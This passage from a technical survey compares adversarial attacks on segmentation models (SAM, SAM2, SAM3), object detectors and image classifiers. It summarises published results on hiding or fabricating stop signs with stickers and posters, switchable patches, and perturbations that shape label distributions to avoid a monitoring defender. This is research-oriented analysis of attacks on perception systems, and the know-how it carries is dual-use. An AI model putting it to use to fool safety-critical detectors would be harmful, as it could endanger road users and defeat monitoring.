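| Budget | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-L | 22.03% | 30.92% | 38.14% | 41.73% |
| SAM-H | 20.07% | 26.58% | 31.57% | 35.17% |

### What would an unattacked image score?

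Zheng and colleagues don't report how much the original and target masks overlap before the attack. The masks probably overlap somewhat, because both usually contain the same clicked point. Two square masks of equal size, each placed at random around the same click, would have an average IoU of about 0.32. If one square covered ten times the area of the other, their IoU couldn't exceed 0.1.

The budget table gives a rough estimate of the overlap without an attack, since a budget of zero leaves the image unchanged. Reducing the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 lowered the mIoU by 8.9 points on SAM-L and 6.5 on SAM-H. If reducing it from 4/255 to zero had the same effect, the unattacked overlap would be 13% to 14% on both models. It should in any case be no more than the 20% to 22% measured at 4/255, unless the small perturbation made the masks less like the target.

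In another of their experiments, they made the extra term ten times as strong, and the mIoU fell to a similar figure, 14.24% on SAM-L and 13.33% on SAM-H. This suggests the attack had lost nearly all control. This evidence is weaker, since a badly tuned perturbation could also push the masks below their original overlap.

If the baseline is about 13% for all three models, the attack achieved about 72% of the possible improvement on SAM-B. The version with the extra term achieved only about 21% on SAM-L and 16% on SAM-H. The attacker influenced the larger models' masks somewhat but was far from controlling them.

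### A less favorable test

Lu, Yang and Wang, in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, tested the same feature-matching attack on 1,000 images with 98,875 masks. They wanted to protect artworks and personal photographs by making it hard to cut objects out of them, so they measured how much SAM's output still overlapped with the correct masks supplied with the images. Lower figures mean more damage. All the attacks in the table were computed on SAM-B at 8/255.

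| Attack | SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attack-SAM* removal with many clicks | 68.07% | 77.14% | 78.71% |
| Pushing features away from the original's | 63.49% | 75.12% | 77.36% |
| Matching another photograph's features | 61.36% | 70.81% | 73.07% |
| Matching a deformed copy's features | 51.53% | 66.07% | 68.96% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the 75.71% that Zheng and colleagues reported. If the original and target masks overlap by about 13%, outputs that overlap the target by 75.71% can overlap the original by at most about 37% on average, by the triangle inequality. Lu and colleagues found a 61.36% overlap with the original, and the overlap fell below 50% for only 32% of the masks.

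Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap. Zheng and colleagues clicked at random positions, which favors large regions such as the sky. Lu and colleagues used several prompts for every mask, so a small object counted as much as a large one. They also used boxes, which give the model the object's rough extent and make a false outline harder to produce. Until someone measures both kinds of overlap on the same images and prompts, the 75.71% is best read as the result for random clicks on 100 photographs.

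The removal attack also did much worse in this test. Zhang and colleagues reported an mIoU of 0.0971 when they computed the attack with 400 clicks, while Lu and colleagues' version with many clicks left an overlap of 68.07%. The comparison is again indirect, because one test used SAM's clean masks as the reference and the other used the masks supplied with the images. Still, erasing masks for clicks or boxes the attacker doesn't know seems harder than the first paper suggested.

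Matching another photograph's features did more damage than pushing the features away from the original, especially on the larger models. Lu and colleagues think that changes away from the original often look like meaningless noise to another encoder, whereas changes toward a real photograph resemble something it recognizes. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches to attack models built on SAM's encoder. Aiming at a target can be a good way to cause errors even when the attacker doesn't care which ones, as in some attacks on classifiers.

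Lu and colleagues' own method perturbs a picture so that its features match those of a deformed copy. To make the copy, it shifts and warps parts of the picture, changing the structure as much as possible while keeping the features close enough for a small perturbation to match. Some of the resulting masks followed the deformation. For example, FastSAM, a faster model for the same task, responded to the prompt "Marble" by marking an area of background where the deformed copy showed part of a marble statue. But the attacker doesn't choose the deformation, because the method searches for the one that causes the most damage.

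### SAM2 and its memory

SAM2 extends SAM to video. The user normally gives a prompt only on the first frame, and the model then follows the object. To segment each new frame, it combines the frame's features with the prompt and with features stored from earlier frames.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Vanish into Thin Air* that attacks designed for SAM work much less well on SAM2. At a budget of 10/255, DarkSAM, an earlier universal attack that stops SAM from segmenting objects, reduced SAM's mIoU by 98.25% of its original value but SAM2's by only 22.26%. When they computed the DarkSAM perturbation on the first frame of a video and added it to all the later ones, it did little damage even at a budget of 32/255. Perturbing a single frame in the middle of a video also had little effect, because the model could rely on its memory of the earlier frames. Perturbing the earlier frames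 did more damage.

Their own attack, UAP-SAM2, uses one perturbation for every frame of every video. The attack optimizes the perturbation to make the object's pixels look like background to the model, move each frame's features away from those of the clean frame, and make the features of consecutive frames differ. When the smallest SAM2 model was prompted with clicks, the attack lowered its mIoU with the correct masks to between 33.67% and 42.47% on three video collections. Across all their tests on clean images and videos, SAM2 models averaged more than 76%.

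None of these objectives specifies a new object for the model to mark. An attacker who wanted a chosen mask in a video would have to produce it in the first frame and keep the model from returning to the original object later. The model's memory could make this harder, because the stored prompt still indicates the original object, but it could also help the attacker if a false mask stored there influences the frames that follow.

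### SAM3 and chosen concepts

SAM3 lets a user ask for a concept in words, which gives an attacker another target. An attacker could try to make the model draw a chosen mask, detect a chosen concept that is absent from the picture, or both.

*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes an attack that suppresses SAM3's masks rather than making it draw a chosen one. The attack uses a single perturbation, computed from 100 training pictures, that is meant to work on any picture with any noun phrase. It lowers the scores of detected objects, shrinks their masks, reduces the overlap with the clean masks and pushes the image's features away from their original values.

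Wang and colleagues measured the damage with average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds the right objects and outlines them accurately. At a budget of 8/255, the average AP over five image collections fell from 59.43 to 18.73. At 4/255, it fell only to 56.73. DarkSAM, recomputed for SAM3, did not lower the average AP, which was 59.52.

When the score-lowering part of the attack targeted only SAM3's presence score, the AP remained at 57.34, even though this score multiplies every object's score and lowering it should therefore erase everything. Targeting only the individual object scores lowered the AP to 37.45, and targeting the product of the two lowered it to 18.73. The presence-only attack may have been weak because it is hard for one fixed perturbation to lower that score across many pictures and phrases.

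A 2026 attack by Zhou and colleagues, which pushes both kinds of score toward a negative target, erased masks more completely. Although their perturbation also has to work on many pictures, it reduced SAM3's mIoU on still images from 87.54% to 0.07% with text prompts. To prepare for different users' prompts, they computed the perturbation with the ones that were hardest to defeat. For text, they generated several phrases with similar meanings and kept the one the model scored highest. They chose clicks and boxes in a similar way.

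Boxes were the hardest prompts to attack. On the MOSE video dataset, the average mIoU of three SAM3 models fell from 62.91% to 15.75% with clicks, but only from 65.87% to 27.26% with boxes. If a box helps the model keep segmenting the real object, it probably also makes forcing a mask elsewhere harder for an attacker.

Forging a detection would be harder than erasing one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SAM3 keeps an object only if the product of its object score and presence score is above 0.5. If a bus scores 0.9 on both, the product is 0.81, and lowering either score to 0.55 is enough to discard the bus. To make the model report an absent zebra, an attacker must raise both scores enough for their product to exceed 0.5. The attacker must also make the mask's pixels form the chosen outline.

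Neither of these SAM3 attacks is designed to make the model draw a chosen mask. Wang and colleagues say that making the model detect absent concepts is a separate threat, which they don't study.

Zheng and colleagues' feature matching is a natural method to try, because SAM3's image encoder also computes its features without seeing the prompt. If a perturbation gave a kitchen photograph nearly the same features as a photograph of a zebra, the model might draw the zebra's outline when asked for a zebra. Wang and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging for an attacker, since their attack weakened most when they removed the part that changes the features. But that part only has to move the features away from their original values. Bringing them close to those of a chosen photograph is a stricter requirement, and the two tests of how well this works on the original SAM gave conflicting results.

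## Is it harder to make a detector report an absent object than miss a present one?

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. An attacker can try to remove a box, add one, or change a box's label. Neither removing nor adding a box is harder in every comparison. Making a detector report a false object of any class is about as easy as making it report nothing at all. When the false object had to belong to a particular class, hiding a real object usually succeeded more often, though not in most of the road tests described below. Most of the detectors in these tests date from 2015 to 2020, so the success rates may not hold for current models.

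### How the scores decide

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how YOLO v2, a fast detector from 2016, scores candidate boxes. The detector divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, for a total of 1,805 candidates. Each candidate has a box confidence, which estimates whether it contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. The detector multiplies the box confidence by the highest class probability and drops the candidate if the product is below a threshold. It then drops any remaining box that largely overlaps a higher-scoring one.

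To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to lower the score of every candidate box that could be reported as the sign below the detector's threshold. Suppose three overlapping candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.25. The detector normally reports only the first, but if the attack lowers that score to 0.1, the detector reports the second instead. Eykholt and colleagues therefore minimize the highest stop-sign probability found in any box. To make the detector report a stop sign that isn't there, an attacker needs only one candidate above the threshold, which suggests that this should be easier.

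Other features of the detector also make removal easier. The candidates around an object depend on much the same pixels, so one change can lower all their scores, as with neighbouring pixels in a mask. Each score is the product of a box confidence and a class probability, so creating a detection may require raising two numbers, as with SAM3. Eykholt and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1, so a box confidence above 0.2 and a class probability above 0.5 were enough. Candidates in an empty background probably start far below that.

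The more precisely the attacker specifies the false object, the fewer combinations of candidate and class can produce it. If any object anywhere is acceptable, there are 1,805 × 80, or 144,400, combinations. Requiring a stop sign leaves 1,805, and requiring it to be centered in one particular cell leaves five. If the box must also have a certain size, the attack has to control its coordinates too. These counts show how many options the attacker gives up, but they don't measure difficulty, because some combinations are much easier to reach than others.

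The answer also depends on the detector's score threshold, because raising it makes real objects easier to hide and false ones harder to create. Suppose a real sign scores 0.9 and a patch of background scores 0.05. At a threshold of 0.8, the sign's score has to fall by just over 0.1 for the sign to disappear, while the background's has to rise by 0.75 to become a false sign. At a threshold of 0.25, the sign's score has to fall by just over 0.65, while the background's has to rise by only 0.2.

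### Three goals on the same detectors

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, compared attacks that make all objects vanish, fabricate false ones, or change the labels of real ones. The attacks had full access to the detectors and used a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The vanishing attack lowers the detector's loss, calculated as if the picture contained no objects, and the fabrication attack raises the same loss, so their formulas differ by little more than a sign, as do those of the two basic attacks on classifiers.

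The table shows each detector's mean average precision (mAP), the AP averaged over all classes, on PASCAL VOC photographs. Lower values mean more damage. For the relabeling attacks, the target was the wrong class with either the highest or the lowest predicted probability.

| Detector | No attack | Vanishing | Fabrication | Relabeling, most likely | Relabeling, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
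| YOLOv3, Darknet53 | 83.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 71.84 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD300 | 76.11 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |

Fabrication did more damage than vanishing on four of the five detectors, but this is weak evidence that fabrication is easier. An earlier report, *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), used a different fabrication loss that also covered the positions and labels of the boxes. With that loss, fabrication did less damage than vanishing on three of the four detectors tested on the same dataset. Which one does more damage seems to depend on the details of the attack.

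The mAP also doesn't measure how well the attacker controlled the output. The fabrication attack produced many imprecise boxes with high confidence, but the attacker chose neither their classes nor their positions. Chow and colleagues count fabrication as successful if the detector returns more boxes than it did for the clean image, so adding one box anywhere scores 100% on that image. They measure vanishing by the share of the original objects that no longer have a matching box, so hiding nine of ten objects scores 90%.

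Of the three goals, only relabeling involved a specified class. When the target was the least likely class, nearly every object got a wrong label, but fewer than 80% got the target label. The more likely target was easier to reach. Attacks on image classifiers show the same pattern.

Choosing the kind of error added little or no computing time. On the first detector in the table, a vanishing attack took 0.77 seconds per image and relabeling objects to the least likely class took 0.96 seconds, including the time for detection. An untargeted attack, which gives the attacker less control, took 0.98 seconds. In four example pictures, the untargeted attack made Faster R-CNN report false objects in three and no objects in the fourth.

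### Stickers and posters

Researchers have also compared the two goals using physical patches, which are printed patterns that a camera captures as part of the scene. A patch can have any printable color and isn't bound by the usual limit of a few brightness steps, but it covers only part of the picture and has to work from different distances and angles.

Eykholt and colleagues filmed a stop sign while approaching it from 30 feet away, and counted the frames in which YOLO v2 failed to detect it. They either covered the whole sign with a printed poster or put two rectangular stickers on it. The poster hid the sign in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors, and the stickers in 85.0% and 63.5%. To make YOLO v2 detect stop signs that weren't there, they put several copies of a different sticker on a wall and a cupboard and filmed from within 10 feet. YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to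 79% of frames, depending on the video.

Hiding objects worked better than creating them in this comparison, but Eykholt and colleagues call the creation results preliminary. They spent much less time optimizing the creation attack and simulated fewer changes in viewing conditions, which they think explains why its success varied so much.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, put more work into both goals. To hide a real stop sign, they covered 20% to 25% of it with stickers. To make one appear, they put up a 60-by-60-centimeter poster designed to be detected as a stop sign. They filmed both from up to 25 meters away and at angles up to 60 degrees, then ran YOLOv3 on the videos.

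The two attacks worked best under opposite conditions. Hiding succeeded in an average of 89% of frames at 20 to 25 meters but only 70% at 10 to 15 meters. It also worked better from the side, averaging 83% at an angle of 60 degrees and 60% from straight ahead. On a cloudy day, the false sign appeared in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 meters from every angle. From straight ahead, it appeared in over 80% at all distances, above the average for hiding from that direction. On a sunny day, the false sign's success rate fell quickly beyond 15 meters.

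Zhao and colleagues explain that distance and wide angles blur the features that make the poster look like a stop sign to the detector. Distance also makes a real sign harder to detect, which helps the hiding attack. Wide angles don't have that effect, since YOLOv3 detected an unaltered sign about as well from the side. The researchers credit their method for the hiding attack's success at those angles.

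They also filmed the sign and the poster with a phone from inside a passing car. The table shows the share of frames in which each attack succeeded.

| Test | Hiding a sign | Making a sign appear |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road, 6 km/h | 75% | 63% |
| Straight road, 30 km/h | 72% | 76% |
| Crossroad, 6 km/h | 64% | 81% |
| Crossroad, 30 km/h | 60% | 78% |

Making a sign appear worked better in three of the four tests, even though the attacker had to produce a particular class. But the attacker controlled the poster's entire surface, whereas the hiding attack left at least three-quarters of the real sign visible. The false sign also appeared where the poster stood, so the attack didn't have to create an object in an untouched part of the picture.

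Which is harder can also depend on the detector. When Zhao and colleagues ran outdoor videos of the YOLOv3 attacks through Mask R-CNN, a different detector, hiding attacks succeeded in 9% of frames and appearing attacks in 56.2%. They suggest that Mask R-CNN's training made it very sensitive to stop signs, which would make real signs harder to hide and false ones easier to create.

### When the label has to be right

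Hiding objects was clearly the most successful of three attack goals in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), which tested patches against a detector that identifies goods in a mock-up of an unmanned store. The other two goals require a new label, and the paper tested them with five arbitrarily chosen target classes. The average success rates were as follows:

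| Goods | Hiding | Creating an object | Changing a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks | 69.1% | 24.0% | 10.1% |
| Fruit | 77.6% | 44.6% | 10.2% |

Some failed attempts created or changed an object but gave it a class other than the attacker's target. These would count as successes for an attacker who only wanted an error. For a few target classes, attacks succeeded on most of the original objects, so the averages also depend on which classes the researchers picked.

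*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single printed patch for two goals. The idea of a patch that the attacker can switch on goes back to *TPatch* (2024), whose pattern takes effect when sound waves disturb the camera's motion sensors. SwitchPatch instead responds to visible changes, such as colored light or a traffic cone placed nearby. In one physical test, the patch was meant to leave a stop sign detectable under normal light, hide it under one color of light, and make it look like a traffic light under another.

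| Result in the physical test | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign detected correctly without colored light | 84.4% | 83.8% | 93.7% |
| Sign hidden | 98.9% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| Sign labeled as a traffic light | 60.2% | 58.8% | 69.2% |
| Both attacks succeed | 45.5% | 48.7% | 36.7% |

Hiding an object again worked more often than producing a chosen label. When a vehicle drove toward the patch, hiding succeeded in 75% to 88% of frames and relabeling in 46% to 72%, depending on the detector and distance. The gap was much smaller when the patch was added to images digitally, with 91% to 96% success for hiding and 75% to 92% for relabeling. Printing and lighting therefore seem to have reduced the success of relabeling more than that of hiding.

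The bottom row of the table is harder to interpret. If hiding succeeds on 96.1% of frames and relabeling on 69.2% of the same frames, both must succeed on at least 65.3%, but the reported figure for Faster R-CNN is 36.7%. The rates must come from different sets of frames or use different criteria, so they don't show how much combining the two goals lowers the attacker's success rate.

Simulations with an object as the trigger give a better indication. On three detectors, a patch that had to stay harmless until the trigger appeared and then hide the sign did both in 70% to 88% of tests. A patch that had to switch between two attacks achieved both in only 42% to 55%. On semantic segmentation models, switching between two attacks worked in at least 88% of tests. Jiang and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to segmentation models' greater use of the surroundings. The output format may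 also contribute, because hiding a sign from a segmentation model means relabeling the sign's pixels, which makes the two goals more alike than they are in a detector.

Removal can also become harder when the attacker wants to hide only one kind of object. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, put a patterned translucent sticker on the camera lens to hide every stop sign while leaving other objects detectable. It hid 42.27% of stop signs, and the detector still found nearly 80% of the other objects. Placing the sticker on the lens rather than the sign may also have limited its success, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those for patches on signs.

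### One frame or many

A car's response to a sign depends on how its software combines many frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected a real system to follow the majority of frames, in which case hiding a sign in 63.5% of them would be enough. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that many commercial systems instead keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed its position. The paper's mathematical analysis concludes that this memory makes hiding a sign from the whole system at least as hard as making one appear.

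For example, suppose a system remembers any sign it detects in a single frame, and the results in different frames are independent. An attack that hides a real sign in 90% of frames has a 35% chance of hiding it in all ten frames of a ten-frame sequence. An attack that creates a false sign in 10% of frames has a 65% chance of producing at least one detection in the same number of frames. If the system instead reported a sign only when it detected one in most frames, the hiding attack would almost always succeed and the false-sign attack would almost always fail.

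## How much can one perturbation control, and is any output out of reach?

Metzen and colleagues' universal pattern for street scenes forces the same map on every photograph. A single perturbation can also give each image its own chosen output. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, picked a separate label for each of up to about 160 images and found one perturbation that produced all of them. The method is an ordinary targeted attack, except that it averages the loss over n images, each image xᵢ with its own target tᵢ:

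- minimize (1/n) Σ J(xᵢ + δ, tᵢ), summed over the n images

Fort attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using one perturbation per batch of images and drawing each image's target at random from the 1,000 classes. In batches of about 160 images or fewer, every image had its target label after 200 steps. In larger batches, more images reached their targets in total but some failed, probably because the search concentrated on the easier ones. The loss also keeps falling as confidence rises on images that already have their target label. Ignoring those images, as Ozbulak and colleagues did with pixels that already had their target label, might raise the batch size at which every image reaches its target.

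These perturbations were well above the common budget of 8/255, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could set 160 labels with a barely visible change. However, the largest change to any value shrank as image size increased, and the number of images under control grew roughly with the logarithm of image size. The images were small CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, not ImageNet photographs, but that probably matters less because the attack worked about equally well on random noise.

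One perturbation can give many images different chosen labels only if the images differ enough from each other. Fort added different random noise to each of 64 copies of one picture, then tried to give the copies 64 random labels with one perturbation. This failed with faint noise because the copies were nearly identical. The attack worked as well as it did on 64 separate pictures only when the noise was so strong that the classifier no longer recognized the original. An attacker would therefore have trouble using one fixed pattern to give successive frames from a stationary camera different labels.

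An attacker can get several chosen labels from one perturbation by changing its strength. Fort computed a perturbation that made the classifier give a picture of an airplane a different chosen label at each of five strengths, from one to five times the original. Another perturbation produced the same wrong label at every strength from 1 to 60, and the label held up to about 160. Fort also mixed two perturbations in 288 different proportions and arranged the resulting labels in a grid so that "laptop" labels spelled "AGI" and "turtle" labels outlined a tortoise, on a background of "daisy" labels.

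### Counting the regions around an image

Fort uses the 160 images to estimate how many separate regions of confidently assigned labels surround each image. Suppose there are N such regions within reach, and landing in one gives a random label out of C. The chance that a perturbation gives all n images their targets is then (1/C)ⁿ. With about N perturbations to try, an attacker can expect a success if N · (1/C)ⁿ is at least 1, which means

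- N ≥ Cⁿ

For 1,000 classes and 160 images, that is 10⁴⁸⁰ regions. Fort gives a looser figure, 10 to a power on the order of 100, and concludes that no defender could add an example from every region to the training set.

The estimate treats each region around an image as a single attempt, but two perturbations can land in the same region around one image and in different regions around another. For example, given 160 images, a two-class classifier could have the label near the first image depend only on whether the first input value is raised or lowered, the label near the second image only on the second value, and so on. The attacker could then produce any of the 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of labels by raising or lowering each of the 160 values. The formula would give 2¹⁶⁰ regions per image, although each image has only two.

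If an attacker can produce every combination of labels, there must be at least Cⁿ different perturbations, one for each combination. That doesn't mean any single image has that many regions around it. The grid of 288 mixtures is more direct evidence of variety around one image, though on a far smaller scale.

The number of images an attack can control also depends on the model. Fort trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked averages of their logits. Averaging more networks reduced how many of 128 images the attack could control. A ResNet-50 trained on randomly assigned labels was easier to control than one trained on the real labels.

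### Images the attacker hasn't seen

Fort computed each perturbation for a known set of images. For one perturbation to give new images different chosen labels, something in each image has to determine its label. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), the image's class does this, and one perturbation moves images of a chosen source class to a chosen target class. Sending several source classes to the same target is harder, because one pattern has to work on more varied images.

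*Semantic Router* (2025) uses one perturbation to send each class of image to a separate target, in language models that also accept images. According to the paper, the perturbation's features dominate those of the image, so all images move to a distant region of the model's feature space. The remaining differences between the classes then deflect the images slightly toward their different targets.

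### Choosing how often each label appears

An attacker may care about the overall mix of labels more than about any one of them. A defender who monitors a classifier could notice if one label suddenly became much more common. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, therefore choose the targets at random, with probabilities that produce a chosen mix. If pᵢ is the share of inputs in class i, qⱼ is the desired share of label j, and mᵢⱼ is the probability of turning class i into label j, the attacker needs

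- Σ pᵢ · mᵢⱼ = qⱼ for every label j, summed over the classes i

Among the solutions, they look for one that leaves as few labels correct as possible. With three equally common classes, for example, an attacker could turn every A into B, every B into C and every C into A. Every label would be wrong, but each class would still make up a third of the total.

To produce some mixes of labels, the attacker has to leave some inputs correctly labeled. For example, if 90% of all inputs are to be labeled A, at most 67% can be inputs that really belong to B or C, so at least 23% must be real A's with their correct label.

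Vadillo and colleagues tested the idea on a classifier of spoken commands with 12 classes. They perturbed each recording separately, choosing only among the labels that an attack could reach for that recording within the distortion limit. They tried 100 random target mixes of labels and four ways of computing the probabilities. At a limit of 0.05 on their scale for audio, three of the four methods brought each label's share to within 9 percentage points of the desired one on average, with a mean error of about 3 points. The most accurate of the three changed 79.7% of the labels, compared with a possible maximum of 87.5%.

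The distortion limit mattered much more than the method. At the smallest limit, 0.0005, the attacker could cause only 3.9% of recordings to be misclassified, leaving almost no choice of labels. Vadillo and colleagues suggest future work on producing a chosen mix of labels with a single universal perturbation.

### Choosing a task

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made image classifiers perform a different task without specifying the output for each image. In one test, they made an ImageNet classifier count squares. They placed a 36-by-36 picture of white squares at the center of a 299-by-299 image and filled the rest with a computed pattern, called an adversarial program. The first ten ImageNet labels stood for the numbers 1 to 10, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

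The attacker adjusts the program on many examples to raise the probability of the label that stands for the correct answer. The same program then works on new pictures. Elsayed and colleagues tested six networks on this task and on recognizing MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images. They also tried digits with shuffled pixels, and untrained networks with random weights.

| Task | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
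|---|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6% | 99.99% |
| MNIST digits | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| MNIST digits, pixels shuffled | 96.8% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| MNIST digits, untrained networks | 10.3% | 93.3% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on each task. The shuffled digits look nothing like photographs, so the networks' accuracy doesn't seem to depend on the new task resembling the old one. Training on ImageNet still helped, since only one of the six untrained networks came close to its trained version. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the untrained networks may have done worse simply because their random weights were badly scaled.

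Reprogramming wouldn't work on a linear model. Each score is the sum of a term from the small picture and a term from the program, so the program adds the same amount to a score whatever the picture shows. It can make "ostrich" more likely for every picture, but it can't change how the score depends on the number of squares. In a deep network, the program can change how later layers respond to the picture.

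In the counting task, the program covers 98.6% of the image and can use the full brightness range, so it is much larger than an ordinary perturbation. That may be why adversarial training did not make a network harder to reprogram. The adversarially trained version reached 97.52% accuracy on digits, and the ordinary version reached 97.53%. Elsayed and colleagues also reprogrammed networks, with lower accuracy, using smaller programs, nearly invisible ones, and a program hidden together with a shuffled digit inside an ordinary photograph.

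The attacker in this scenario supplies the whole image and wants the answer, for example to solve visual puzzles on someone else's photo service. The results therefore show how flexibly a network responds to its input, but they don't show that an attacker could dictate its output on another person's photograph. Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10 because no program could do better or because a better one is hard to find.

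### Does every output have an input?

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, ask whether a trained network can produce every possible output if there is no limit on the input. Mathematicians call a function with this property surjective. Jiang and Haghtalab prove it for a block that is common in modern networks, including transformers:

- g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

LN is layer normalization, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard average and spread, then multiplies each by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. The function f can be any continuous function, such as a group of network layers. The block adds the result to its original input.

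The proof shows that some x gives g(x) = y, for any chosen y:

1. However large x is, normalization keeps the length of LN(x) below a fixed limit. Since f is continuous, the length of f(LN(x)) also has an upper limit, M.
2. Define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). Its length is never more than ‖y‖ + M.
3. Take a ball around the origin with radius ‖y‖ + M + 1. F sends every point of the ball to a point inside the same ball.
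4. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous function from a ball to itself leaves at least one point where it is. At that point, x = y − f(LN(x)), which rearranges to g(x) = y.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose g(x) = x + h(x), where h is continuous and always between −3 and 3, and the attacker wants an output of 10. At x = 7 the output is at most 10, and at x = 13 it is at least 10. Since g is continuous, it must equal 10 somewhere from x = 7 to x = 13.

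A chain of such blocks is also surjective, because each block can produce whatever input the next one needs. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that transformers can produce any final features if an attacker can set the initial features freely. Their main example from vision is image generation with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture. If the generation process adds no further randomness, almost any picture has some initial noise that produces it.

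The result depends on adding back the copy of x. Without it, some common components have outputs that no input can produce:

- **Two-layer perceptrons.** These compute W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. ReLU never returns a negative number, so if all the weights in W₂ that lead to the first output are positive, that output can't fall below its constant in b₂. With a constant of 0.5, an output of 0.4 is impossible.
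- **Softmax attention.** This mixes information from different positions in a sequence, with weights that add up to 1. For some settings, a very large input gets almost no weight, so it can't produce a large output.

A small version of the attention example has two positions with one number each. The first output equals the first input, a. The second output is a weighted average of a and the second input, b, with weights proportional to e^(−ab) and e^(−b²). If the first output has to be 0, then a = 0 and the second output is b · e^(−b²) / (1 + e^(−b²)). This is at most about 0.28, at about b = 0.86, so no input gives a first output of 0 and a second output of 1.

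These counterexamples cover too wide a range of weights to be a rare coincidence, but they don't apply to every perceptron or attention layer. The positive result for the normalized block, by contrast, holds for all weights.

### An input somewhere and an input nearby

For an attacker with a particular photograph, a chosen output is within reach only if three things are true:

- some input makes the model return the output
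- such an input lies within the budget around the photograph
- the attacker can find it

Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem shows only that an input producing the chosen output exists, and only if input values can be any real numbers. Pixel values have a fixed range. In the single-number example, if x must lie between 0 and 1, the output can't exceed 4, so it can't be 10. The theorem also assumes that a block has as many inputs as outputs. If a network's first layer turned 768 pixel values into 1,024 features, most combinations of features would correspond to no image, even if pixel values were unlimited.

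For an ordinary classifier, it is usually easy to show that some image gets a given label. A single photograph that the model labels "ostrich" proves it for "ostrich". But some labels can be impossible to reach, for example if a label's last-layer weights are exactly the average of two other labels' weights and the layer has no bias terms. Its logit is then always the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both.

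The last step of the proof shows that the input x differs from the desired output y by at most M, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that x is near the attacker's photograph. In another proof, Jiang and Haghtalab show that a stack of transformer blocks changes the features at each position by at most a fixed distance D. So if an attacker changes the initial features at a position by a distance ε, the final features there can change by at most ε + 2D. An attacker with a small budget therefore can't reach features farther away than that, although some input elsewhere produces them. This limit doesn't rule out forcing a chosen label, which may need a much smaller change.

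Finding out whether an input that produces the chosen output lies within the perturbation budget therefore depends mostly on experiments and on theories about distance, such as concentration of measure. A successful attack on a label proves that such an input exists within the budget, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the attacker may have missed one.

Jiang and Haghtalab note that finding an input that produces a chosen output may be intractable in the worst case, but that this gives little protection in practice. They used gradient descent to search for inputs that made GPT-2, an early language model, produce 45 chosen texts, 25 of which were strings of up to 50 random words. The search succeeded every time and took about 10 seconds per word or word fragment. However, it adjusted the model's internal representation of the input directly, with no limit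 on the size of the changes, so an attacker who can only type words has less freedom.

### Are there enough perturbations?

Even a small budget allows far more perturbations than there are possible binary masks, so the number of masks alone doesn't put any of them out of reach. A color image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 3,145,728 values. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can shift each value by −8 to +8 steps, which gives 17 options, or about 4.09 bits of choice. The whole image offers about 12.9 million bits, while a binary mask of the same size needs one bit per pixel, or about 1.05 million.

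Values near black or white have fewer options, but even if every value could move in only one direction, the total would be about 10 million bits. With a budget of one brightness step, each value has three options and the total is about 5 million bits, still nearly five times as many as the mask needs.

Counting therefore doesn't rule out any individual mask, but it also doesn't show that any mask is reachable, because a vast number of different perturbations may all leave the output unchanged.

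The number of bits available in a perturbation limits how much it can control at once. At 8/255, 12.9 million bits are available, but thirteen independent masks of this size need about 13.6 million. An attacker therefore can't use one perturbation to force any mask they choose on each of 13 photographs, or for each of 13 clicks on one photograph. Similar targets need fewer bits, so this limit doesn't rule out an attack that works on many clicks with ordinary masks.

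For labels, the same limit is very high. Choosing one of 1,000 labels takes about 10 bits, so choosing labels for Fort's 160 images took about 1,600. A perturbation to a 224-by-224 image can encode about 615,000 bits at a budget of 8/255, enough to choose labels for more than 61,000 images. If 160 is close to the real maximum, the limit must come from how the network responds to perturbations, because there are more than enough perturbations to choose from.

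### Masks finer than the model can draw

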